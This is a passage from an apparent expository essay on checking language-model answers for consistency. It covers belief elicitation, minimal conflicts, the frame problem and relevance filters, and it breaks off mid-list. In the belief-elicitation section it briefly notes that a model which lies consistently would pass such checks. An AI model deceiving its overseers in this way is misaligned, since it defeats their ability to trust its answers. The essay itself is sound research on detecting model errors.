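# Deciding which beliefs are relevant when checking an AI answer for consistency

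## Beliefs, justifications and conflicts

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and developers usually train it further to answer questions. People now ask these models questions whose answers they cannot easily verify. Even without knowing the right answer, they can do a consistency check by asking the model about related matters and seeing whether all its answers could be true at once. If they could not, at least one answer is false.

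A model can be prompted to classify almost any statement as true or false, so the set of statements related to an answer has no natural limit. The conflicts a check can find therefore depend on which statements someone chooses to ask about and how far they follow the reasons behind them.

### One train, three statements

A traveller asks a model about a connection, and the model answers, "You can catch the 14:00 train." When asked other questions, it also answers that the traveller's incoming train arrives at 13:50 and that the walk between the platforms takes 15 minutes.

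Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. The traveller can arrive at 13:50 and catch the 14:00 if the walk is short. The traveller can also catch the 14:00 after a 15-minute walk if the incoming train arrives at 13:40. A 13:50 arrival and a 15-minute walk are compatible too, but they put the traveller on the platform at 14:05, too late for the 14:00.

A *belief* of a model here is a statement the model affirms when asked whether it is true. This is a working definition and does not imply anything about the model's inner states. The three statements form a *minimal conflict* (technically, a minimal unsatisfiable subset), which is a set of statements that cannot all be true, though the rest could be if any one were dropped. The *consistency judge* decides whether a given set of statements can all be true. It may be a person, another model, or a solver, which is a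 program that checks this for logical formulas.

Now suppose the traveller asks why the connection works. The model might output the statements that the incoming train arrives at 13:50 and that this is ten minutes before the departure. These form a *justification*, a set of statements offered as joint support for the answer. *Expansion* means asking for the reasons behind those statements, and then for the reasons behind those reasons. The resulting statements and the rules that link them make up a belief graph. The *depth* of a statement is the number of rounds of asking between it and the answer. If the request for a justification counts as the first round, the arrival time is at depth 1 and the timetable that supports it is at depth 2.

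The justification does not mention the walk. The model affirms the walk when asked about it, but the walk does not support the answer, so a request for supporting reasons may never reveal it. A check that examines only some of the beliefs that could bear on the answer is a *truncated check*. In practice every check is truncated, and one that stops before reaching the walk would pass the answer.

A further belief removes the conflict. The 14:00 on the ticket is in the time of a neighbouring zone, one hour behind the station's clocks, so the train leaves at 15:00 station time and the traveller has 55 minutes to spare. In strict logic, adding a statement to a contradictory set never makes it consistent. But the three statements contradicted each other only under the unstated assumption that all the times refer to the same clock, and the time-zone belief shows that this assumption is false.

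A missing belief can cause the checker to overlook a conflict, as when the walk is left out, or to report a conflict that does not exist, as when the time zone is left out.

### Consistency is not truth

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the idea of commitment to explain why we should expect a model's statements to fit together. Anyone who asserts a statement takes on further statements that they cannot then deny without incoherence. People mostly work these out by everyday inference rather than pure deduction. For example, saying "You can catch the 14:00" commits the speaker to the traveller being on the platform in time. A consistency check tests whether the model's other statements are consistent with such commitments.

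A model's beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a model believes that the incoming train arrives at 13:30, the walk takes 15 minutes and the connection leaves at 14:00. These beliefs fit together, but they may all be wrong if the model learned last year's timetable. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues more generally that a model's outputs can be coherent without a proper basis, and that the reverse also happens. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found such errors when they averaged the results of 16 models on each question in six standard test sets. On some questions, including a sizeable cluster in high-school statistics, the models kept giving wrong answers however the surrounding text varied, so asking again will not expose these errors.

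Conflicts are still worth finding, and Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured how much they reveal. The test uses the law of total probability. For the train, it requires that

P(catch) = P(on time) × P(catch | on time) + P(late) × P(catch | late).

If a model puts the chance of an on-time arrival at 80%, and the chance of catching the connection at 90% when on time and 10% when late, those estimates imply a 74% chance of catching it overall. A direct answer of 90% would be inconsistent with them. Potash asked seven leading models for such estimates in separate calls, on problems with a known correct probability, and compared each direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. Within every model, larger gaps between the two went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). The average error on items with a large gap was 2.2 to 4.8 times the error on items with a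 small one. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth, but that is also why the check is useful when the correct answer is unknown.

The gap alone is not enough to tell which of the two estimates is wrong. On the inconsistent items of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the direct answer had an average error of 1.68, against 1.25 for the assembled one. (Errors are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p); near even chances, 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.) For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer was better, at 0.89 against 1.41. For GLM 5.3, the two were equally bad. Always trusting the assembled answer would therefore have helped with Gemini and hurt with Claude. Likewise, the conflict gives the traveller a reason not to rely on all three statements, but finding the false one takes outside evidence, such as the departure board.

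### Finding out what a model believes

The obvious method is to ask. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn this into a measure of how strongly a model believes a statement p. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model. Add up the probability it gives to all replies that assent, as(p), and to all replies that dissent, ds(p). The strength of belief, or credence, is then

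cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The division does not account for evasive replies. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for a model that lies. Consistency checks have the same weakness, since a model that lied consistently would pass them.

Other researchers define belief in a similarly modest way. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, uses "beliefs" to mean only the probability estimates that a prompt elicits. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) say a model believes something to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps explain and predict its behaviour. They mention the philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-beliefs" for readers who find even this too strong. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026)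 use the model's internal activity instead of its replies. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on that activity to sort statements into true, false and neither.

Asking a model what it believes is easy, but the answer depends on how it is asked. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), probabilities elicited repeatedly with the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.10. Telling the model that a different scoring rule would apply moved them by about 0.12.

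Whether the questions share a conversation matters even more. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that an event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it. When each question had its own conversation, violations occurred in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations.

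This is a reason to use separate conversations when looking for errors. In a single conversation, the model's earlier replies are in context and its later ones can conform to them, which removes the conflict without necessarily removing the mistake. Separate conversations add noise, so Potash asks each question in three wordings and separates the persistent part of the gap from the part that varies. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over several askings would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but leave much of Gemini's.

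### Do models have stable beliefs?

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested models of about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and found that their answers agreed across paraphrases less than 70% of the time.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026). The study used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder gave each of nine models 16 prompts per case. In three they asked for a probability in some form, and in the other thirteen they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient if a missed case is four times as bad as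 a needless screening, or whether to accept a bet at stated odds.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, the degree of belief, drives all 16 answers, and a higher number can only make the matching action more likely. If a language model has something like a belief about the case, that number, inferred from one group of answers, should predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and explained 60 to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much worse for weak models. Allowing a second hidden number made almost no difference. In the best models, the answer to a single direct request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking directly loses little information.

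They also found that a model's belief depends partly on the conversation. For two of the models, they sampled five chains of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the replies came from differences between the chains of reasoning.

This is good evidence that capable models have steady beliefs about one unknown at a time, but not that their beliefs about different things fit together, which is what a consistency check tests. A model could have a steady belief about the arrival time and another about the walk, and both could still clash with its answer.

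Wu and colleagues proposed in August 2026 to drop the assumption of a single coherent outlook and treat a model as "a mixture of views". Each view is a complete assignment of true or false to the basic statements, and each has a probability. How far one statement supports another then depends on the total probability of the views in which the first is true and the second false: the less there is, the stronger the support. The train shows what such a mixture could do to a consistency check. Suppose a model consists of three equally likely views:

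| View | You can catch the 14:00 | Arrival at 13:50 | Walk of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false |
| B | true | false | true |
| C | false | true | true |

Each of the three views is consistent, and each statement is true in two of them. A checker who asks each question many times and keeps the majority reply will therefore record all three statements as beliefs, even though they conflict and no single view contains them all. Asking more times only makes this result more certain. The warning is still correct, because the traveller can't rely on all three statements, but the conflict doesn't come from a single confused line of reasoning.

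Wu and colleagues assess views indirectly, by putting a neutral sentence on the same topic before a question and measuring how far the distribution of answers shifts. Stable answers were more often correct. On short factual questions, this measure separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than repeating the identical prompt (0.823 against 0.792, where 0.5 is chance). On the statistics questions, it scored only 0.597.

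Less neutral contexts have a much larger effect. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, cut its accuracy to 33.8%. Answers held up better when the model also got neighbouring facts right. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the questions whose neighbouring facts the model knew best and by 28.8% for those whose neighbouring facts it knew worst. Dies and colleagues find something similar with their probes. A model may be as sure that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but not have ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. To score a belief, they take each other statement the model has not rejected and check whether the belief stays above the threshold for belief given that statement. The score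 is the share of statements for which it does. The typical score across 12 models was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. Among equally strong beliefs, those with low scores usually shifted more when a user challenged them.

Context can also shift a model's general outlook. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe and alive, and the answers varied little across repeat runs. But when they put a 171-word contemplative text before a second, broader survey, more than half of the positions in that survey shifted. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* that conversation could lead models to give up even elementary facts, though some newer models resisted for longer. A checker should therefore keep the context neutral and the same for every question,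 because otherwise the context may cause the conflicts the checker finds.

### Should a model be coherent at all?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether incoherence is a fault, as the discussion so far has assumed. They distinguish being irrational, which means falling short of the norms of rationality, from being arational, which means that the norms do not apply, as with a toaster. They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text is arational. Its task is to match its training data, which contain countless contradictions, so it performs that task correctly when it reproduces them. People differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

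Further training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire truth as a standard of correctness, and contradictory beliefs cannot all meet that standard. Incoherent degrees of belief are also further from the truth than they need to be. For example, a model might give 60% to catching the train and 60% to missing it. If each figure is scored by its squared distance from the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't), the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever happens. Changing both figures to 50% lowers the total to 0.50 in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case.

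The link to truth is weak because human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues leave this problem open. They also point out that a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness is under two conflicting demands, so a contradiction in its answers may be either a failure of reason or an accurate reproduction of its training data.

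This question matters little for checking an answer. The traveller wants to know about trains, and the three statements cannot all be true, whatever the model ought to be like. The question matters more to someone who wants to blame the model for the conflict or remove it through training.

### The order of the work

Checking an answer for consistency comes down to four steps.

1. Choose the candidates. Out of everything the model would affirm, the checker picks the beliefs that might bear on the answer, which for the train means thinking of the walk. Any rule or procedure for doing this is a *relevance filter*, and behind it lies what philosophers call the frame problem: how to confine oneself to what is relevant without first examining everything.
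2. Expand. The checker asks for the reasons behind the chosen statements, down to some depth. The time zone could surface here, in reply to a question about where the 14:00 comes from.
3. Test the statements together. The consistency judge has to see the whole set, because every pair in the train example passes.
4. Estimate what the check missed. The figure that matters is *conflict coverage*, the share of existing conflicts that the check would find. If it would find nine in ten, a clean result means a good deal. If it would find one in ten, the traveller has learned almost nothing about the 14:00.

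## The frame problem and the limits of exhaustive checking

A checker has to choose which beliefs to examine because there are too many combinations to check them all. A harder problem, which would remain even with enormous computing power, is that nobody can say in advance which beliefs might bear on an answer. Philosophers have argued about this since the late 1970s and call it the frame problem.

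### The cost of checking everything

A set of n beliefs has 2^n subsets, because each belief is either in a subset or out of it. Twenty beliefs have about a million subsets, and 300 have more subsets than the observable universe has atoms.

The checker can sometimes avoid going through the subsets. If a whole set of beliefs is consistent, every subset is too, so one test is enough. But that test can be very slow. Suppose the beliefs are built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". The obvious method is to try every way of making the simple statements true or false, and see whether any makes all the beliefs true. For 100 simple statements there are 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

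Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, and it is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. Modern solvers exploit the structure of a problem and can often handle formulas with many thousands of simple statements, but they aren't guaranteed to do so every time.

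A single test of the whole set is also of limited use. A large set of beliefs almost certainly contains a contradiction somewhere, so the result will be "inconsistent" whether or not the answer is involved. To learn about the answer, the checker has to search smaller sets for a minimal conflict that includes it. Checking only pairs would miss the conflict over the 14:00 train, which appears only when three statements are combined. Among 1,000 beliefs there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and a consistency judge that took one second per triple would need more than five years to check all the triples.

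Better solvers and faster models will make these checks faster, but the calculation started from a list of 1,000 beliefs, and someone had to decide which beliefs to include.

### The frame problem in logic

The original frame problem was narrower. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, when they were trying to make programs reason about actions in formal logic. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. We would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. The two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

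The programmer can add rules, called frame axioms, that state what an action does not change. For example, one rule states that moving an object does not change its colour, and another that painting it does not change its position. Because most actions do not affect most properties, M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

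A single default rule would be much better: an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because it never lets a new premise cancel an old conclusion, and the rule has exceptions that nobody has thought of yet, such as moving the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion, as the time zone cancelled the apparent conflict over the train.

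The early versions went wrong in simple cases, such as the Yale shooting problem, which Chow (2013) describes in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*. Someone loads a gun and a moment later fires it at Fred. In the intended outcome, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But the logic equally allowed an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded and Fred survives, since either way one thing persists and another changes. Researchers have since found several adequate solutions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the technical problem is more or less solved.

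### Why anything may bear on anything

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for a broader question. In 1978 Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts. In 1983 Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, for example, its program has to update the cup's position but not the teapot's or the room temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, the program has to update the spoon's position too. A program with a few dozen stored facts can check them all every time the robot moves, but one with as much knowledge as a person cannot.

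Limiting the program to relevant facts is difficult because, as Fodor argues, relevance depends on what else one believes. In Chow's example, tonight's football result seems unrelated to whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, until we add that the friend's favourite team was playing and that the friend drinks too much whenever it wins. In *Holism Without Tears*, McClamrock (1989) connects a brand of coffee to a vote. If you bought me this brand and the good guys are all boycotting it, I should not let you persuade me to vote Republican. With suitable beliefs in between, almost anything can bear on anything else, so nobody can list the relevant beliefs in advance.

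A reasoner would have to consider everything to be sure of missing nothing relevant. That is impossible, so any reasoner must stop early and risk missing something. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He thought computation works on the local features of a representation, such as its shape, while relevance depends on how a belief relates to everything else one believes. He concluded that treating the mind as a computer could not explain general reasoning.

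A consistency checker has the advantage of a clear target. A belief certainly bears on an answer if the two belong to the same minimal conflict. (Beliefs that remove an apparent conflict, like the time zone, matter too.) But this definition does not help the checker recognise such a belief, because it refers to the other members of the conflict. The 15-minute walk seems consistent with the answer until it is considered together with the arrival and departure times.

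In 1987 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described how programs usually get around this difficulty with the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates the facts that an action directly concerns and leaves the rest unchanged. The robot's program would update the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard and ignore the possibility of a spoon. This takes little computation, and it usually works because most actions change very little.

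Fodor objected that whether an action changes very little depends on which facts we count. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The strategy therefore works only after someone has decided which facts matter. In a consistency check, the equivalent strategy would be to examine only the beliefs that the answer mentions, which would skip the belief about the walk as well as the one about the spoon.

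Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, argued that a program faces a regress if it decides what is relevant by first working out what sort of situation it is in. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example. To see two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out relevant features such as hair and ignore the shadows, which requires a broader context where faces are expected, such as a home. The program must then recognise the home by its relevant features too.

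Wheeler adds that rules of thumb lead to the same regress. A program with many rules for finding relevant information needs a further rule to choose among them. Wheeler also cites a related problem raised by Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A program cannot determine whether an item is relevant before retrieving it, but retrieving every item to check saves no work.

I find that the regress is easier to stop than it sounds, or so Chow's reply suggests.

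A few surface features of a problem can trigger a rule, or the rule can be built in. Either way, it doesn't need another rule to select it, though it will sometimes be applied in the wrong situation.

McClamrock argues that a process can also consult very little of what we know and still benefit from almost any belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to people who know that they are equal, so much of what we know evidently doesn't affect vision. Yet people who see only blotches in a certain picture will usually see a dalmatian once someone tells them it is there. McClamrock suggests that they give the visual system a specific hypothesis to test. If so, the fact that anything may be relevant to anything else does not make reasoning impossible to model, but a model would still need some way to find the right hypothesis.

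### The case for settling for less

People do not consider everything they believe, and they mostly get by. With limited time and memory, they look for a solution that is good enough and then stop, which the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. On this view, Fodor's standard is mistaken. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor relies on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy, and that we should replace it with an achievable one. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Steven Pinker adds that Fodor credits ordinary common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia.

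The most detailed version is in Cherniak's *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983). Perfect consistency would take unlimited memory and time, so if having beliefs required it, nobody would have any. But someone who made no attempt at consistency would not have beliefs either. Cherniak therefore proposes a condition of minimal consistency, under which a person must eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise among their beliefs but need not eliminate all of them.

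Which inconsistencies people eliminate depends on how memory works. Cherniak argues that people can compare beliefs or draw conclusions from them only while those beliefs are in short-term memory, which holds about six items. All other beliefs are stored in long-term memory, in something like a filing system, and people may never compare two beliefs in different files.

Cherniak gives the example of a man called Smith, who holds a lit match near the opening of a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith believes that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame, and he is not suicidal. But he has filed the first belief under means of ignition and the second under means of illumination. Because he is looking for light, he checks only the illumination file.

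Scientists can also fail to connect facts they already know. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures. They also knew that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they filed the first fact as laboratory lore about contamination and the second as theory.

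Cherniak argues that a large memory needs to be divided into files, because searching all of it takes too long and searching a random part would rarely turn up anything useful. Organizing files by subject makes a partial search more useful, since beliefs in the same file are more likely to bear on each other. The size of the files is a compromise, because large files are slow to search and small ones separate beliefs that conflict.

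Suppose a checker sorts 1,000 beliefs into ten files of 100 and compares only the 49,500 pairs that share a file, about a tenth of all pairs. If the conflicting pairs are spread at random, the checker finds about a tenth of them, no better than if it had picked pairs at random. If the filing is good enough that 60% of the conflicting pairs share a file, the same number of comparisons finds 60%. With 100 files of ten, the checker compares under 1% of all pairs, but more conflicting pairs will be split between files. Conflicts among three beliefs are harder to find, because all three have to be in the same file. If these conflicts are spread at random, a checker using ten files finds fewer than one in a hundred.

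Cherniak also applies this account to the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some of them must be wrong. The author's beliefs, including the admission, cannot all be true. Philosophers such as Keith Lehrer concluded that we should not accept the statement "At least some of my beliefs are false", because it guarantees inconsistency. Cherniak replies that whether we should accept it depends on the number of beliefs. Someone who asserts two things and adds that one of them is false is being absurd. But a person's total set of beliefs is so large, and its files so separate, that it is very probably inconsistent already. The admission therefore does little harm and is almost certainly true.

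A checker should therefore test whether the answer itself is part of a contradiction, rather than whether all of the model's beliefs are consistent. Some of those beliefs can be expected to contradict each other, and that alone is no reason to reject a particular answer.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory is a different account of what people attend to. In this theory, information is more relevant the more it changes what someone believes and the less effort it takes to process. People consider what is easiest to process first and stop when they find something relevant enough. Like Cherniak's account, this can explain how people cope without considering everything. But the emphasis on effort is a weakness for consistency checking, because the conflicts everyone has overlooked are likely to be the ones that take effort to see.

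In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek keeps Cherniak's idea of minimal rationality but rejects the division of beliefs into separate files. If files do not constrain each other, a person could believe something in one file and its exact opposite in another, which would make them more irrational than ordinary people are. Hoek instead treats each belief as an answer to a question, and questions can overlap. For example, "How old are Jill and Jack?" and "How old are Jane and Jill?" both include the question of Jill's age. An inconsistency is blatant if two beliefs give incompatible answers to a question they share, and a minimally rational person avoids blatant inconsistencies. Other inconsistencies are opaque, and a rational person can easily have them.

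In Hoek's main example, Joe believes three things: he is free on Wednesday, he has to go to Sarah's birthday party, and the party is on Wednesday. The inconsistency is opaque because these beliefs answer three separate questions, so nothing forces Joe to notice it. It becomes blatant when he combines the date of the party with each of the other two beliefs. He then believes that he is free on Wednesday, when the party takes place, and that he has to go to the party, which is on Wednesday. The first belief answers the question "Do I have to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday?" with no, and the second answers it with yes.

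This lets a checker look for a question that several beliefs bear on, which is a more specific task than opening another file. In the train example, the question would be when the traveller can reach the platform. Hoek names three obstacles to finding such questions. People may lack the concepts to ask them, the questions may involve too many possibilities to work through, or people may not realise which question would help. More computing power helps mainly with the second obstacle.

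### Where should the limit go?

Fodor replied that everyone agrees people limit their search, but this does not explain how they set a sensible limit. Wheeler makes the same point. If the same limit applies in every context, there is no reason to expect it to separate what is relevant from what is not. If the limit varies with the context, something has to recognise the context, which raises the original problem again.

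Fodor argued that the only guaranteed way to assess relevance is to consult all of one's beliefs. The philosopher Richard Samuels thinks a guarantee is too much to ask, since people often fail at this themselves. A mind could use something like the techniques of a web search engine, which quickly finds a useful part of an enormous store. Samuels also expects people to fail exactly when they would have to consult too many of their beliefs. If that holds for consistency checks, the conflicts people miss will tend to be those that involve many beliefs from distant subjects.

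Chow thinks that both sides conflate two problems. The first is how to keep the search small enough to be feasible. Rules of thumb do this, but so would considering only the top three items on one's grocery list. The second is how to make sure that the search finds what is relevant. A search engine does not solve the second problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, it can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

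Chow argues that people do not solve the second problem, and mostly don't try. They do reasonably well because their knowledge is organised, which Chow compares to a bookcase with hundreds of books. Someone looking for a Sherlock Holmes story will find it quickly if the books are ordered by author, and more slowly if they are ordered by genre. If they are in no order, no method will work well except by luck. Even if the books are in order, a person who wants to understand Holmes's methods might also need a biography of Conan Doyle or a book about real detectives, and the order won't show that these are relevant. When the stakes are high, as in science, people stop relying on whatever comes to mind and search in teams for years, though they still miss things.

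This seems right. Fodor is correct that no limit on a search guarantees that everything relevant has been considered. But people never had that guarantee either, so its absence does not show that their reasoning can't be computational.

### Do language models escape the problem?

Fodor and Dreyfus were mainly discussing programs that store facts as sentences and select among them by explicit rules. Language models do neither. A model computes each next word from all the text in front of it, using numerical weights adjusted in training, and no programmer has written a rule for when football is relevant to beer. Dreyfus's regress has less force here because the model does not need a rule for picking rules. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) brings up the frame problem while discussing false model outputs, and presents Dreyfus's argument as one about the limits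 of rule-based systems.

Dreyfus wanted to go further and give up internal representations. In *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, Salay considers that conclusion too hasty. Other philosophers have argued that the frame problem also arises for neural networks.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) presents a benchmark intended to test models directly. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near the café has closed and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum.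 Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models, without worked examples (zero-shot).

Each model could score up to 60 points, ten for each of six criteria such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the new facts. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models scored between 0 and 28. Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to have a real ability to answer the problem.

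The scores are questionable. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and Oka did not compare these grades with human ones. Oka also says that Microsoft's Phi-3 and a compressed version of it gave answers with the same surface content, yet GPT-4o gave one 28 points and the other 19.

The test's design matters more, and would matter just as much with today's much stronger models. All ten facts are in the prompt, so the test measures whether a model can sort a short list into relevant and irrelevant facts, while the frame problem is about what should be on the list. A closer test would ask for the route without providing a list and check whether the answer mentioned that the library might be closed.

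Good answers in ordinary use show that models retrieve relevant material, often very well. But a reader cannot tell from an answer what the model left out, so these answers also do not show that models retrieve all the relevant material.

There is also some evidence that models resemble Cherniak's picture of human memory. The text in front of a model works like short-term memory, and what it absorbed in training works like the long-term store. This would fit the finding by Filbry and colleagues that models are more consistent when related questions share a conversation. The psychologist William McGuire had found something similar in people and called it the Socratic effect: merely asking people to state related beliefs made those beliefs more consistent. In both cases, consistency improved once the beliefs were side by side. (Models may partly be conforming to their earlier replies, so the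 parallel is not exact.)

Human short-term memory holds about six items, while a current model can take in thousands of statements at once. A checker can therefore use much larger files than Cherniak thought possible for people, but someone still has to put the statements in them.

### What a checker can hope for

A guarantee of consistency is possible for a fixed list of statements. If a checker writes down 30 statements in a form that a solver can handle, the solver can often prove that they contain no conflict. Early AI did well at chess and in other small worlds for the same reason, since programmers knew in advance everything that could matter. An ordinary question has no such list, so a proof of consistency covers only the statements that the checker thought to include.

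A method for choosing what to think about can realistically aim to do better than chance. Cherniak argues that no one can ask more of it, because always choosing correctly would require knowing the results beforehand. But a method can beat chance by a wide margin and still miss most conflicts. Suppose a model has 10,000 beliefs that might bear on an answer, and two of them together conflict with it. A checker who examines 100 beliefs at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both. A filter that gives each of the two an independent 50% chance of being included will catch both a quarter of the time. This is about 2,500 times better than chance, but it still misses three out of four such conflicts.

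## Choosing which beliefs to examine

A relevance filter has to pick beliefs before anyone knows which ones conflict with the answer. It relies on signs of a connection that are easier to detect than a conflict, such as shared words, similar meaning or a common topic. Much of the work on these filters is older than language models. Developers of theorem provers and large databases already had millions of stored statements, only a handful of which mattered to any one question.

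### Shared vocabulary

Statements with no terms in common seem unlikely to contradict each other. We can prove something similar about minimal conflicts, which are sets of beliefs that cannot all be true together but become consistent if any one belief is removed. If the beliefs are built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", those in a minimal conflict must be linked by a chain of shared simple statements. To see why, suppose they could be split into two groups with no simple statements in common. Each group would be consistent on its own, because it leaves out at least one belief in the conflict. Since the groups share no simple statements, we could make both true at once, so the beliefs would not conflict after all.

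*Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999) uses a similar idea to define when beliefs concern separate subjects. A set of beliefs splits between two vocabularies if it is equivalent to one statement in the first vocabulary plus one statement in the second. Suppose someone believes only "P and (Q or R)", in a language that also contains S. The finest splitting is {P}, {Q, R}, {S}. Q and R stay together because a belief connects them, and S is separate because the person has no beliefs about it. Parikh proved that exactly one finest splitting always exists when the language is finite. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) extended the proof to infinite languages.

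Parikh gives the example of a person who believes that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful. If the person meets Susan and decides she is not beautiful, they have no reason to reconsider whether Barbara is rich. They would have a reason if they also believed that Barbara had made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model.

If a model's beliefs were consistent and split neatly into parts with separate vocabularies, a checker could test an answer against only the parts that share its terms and miss no inconsistency. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) recommends splitting for a related purpose, building topics into logical accounts of knowledge and belief. But beliefs about trains connect to beliefs about clocks, tickets and platforms, which connect to almost everything else. The definition of splitting also stops being useful once the beliefs are inconsistent,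 as Cherniak thinks any large set is. Everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent set technically splits into as many parts as there are terms.

Huang, van Harmelen and ten Teije (2005), in *Reasoning with Inconsistent Ontologies*, designed a filter for beliefs that are already inconsistent. An ontology is a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations, and merging several of them often produces contradictions. Their program, PION, answers a question from such a catalogue by widening its selection step by step:

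1. Select every statement that shares a name with the question.
2. If these statements settle the question, stop.
3. Otherwise, add every statement that shares a name with one already selected, and try again.
4. If the selection becomes contradictory, leave out some of the new statements so that the rest is consistent.

On four contradictory example ontologies, PION gave the answer a person would expect to 370 of 396 questions, although many of these answers were "undetermined". Only two answers were the opposite of what a person would say. Both came from an ontology in which cows are vegetarians and mad cows are cows that eat the brains of sheep. PION answered that a mad cow is a vegetarian, following the short chain from "mad cow" to "cow" to "vegetarian". The chain to the opposite conclusion is longer because it depends on brains being body parts and sheep being animals, and PION left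 out the statement that sheep are animals.

A consistency checker can widen its selection in the same way, but stop when it finds a contradiction. Suppose it starts from "You can catch the 14:00 train" and has three beliefs to choose from:

- The incoming train arrives at 13:50.
- Everyone who arrives has a 15-minute walk to the other platform.
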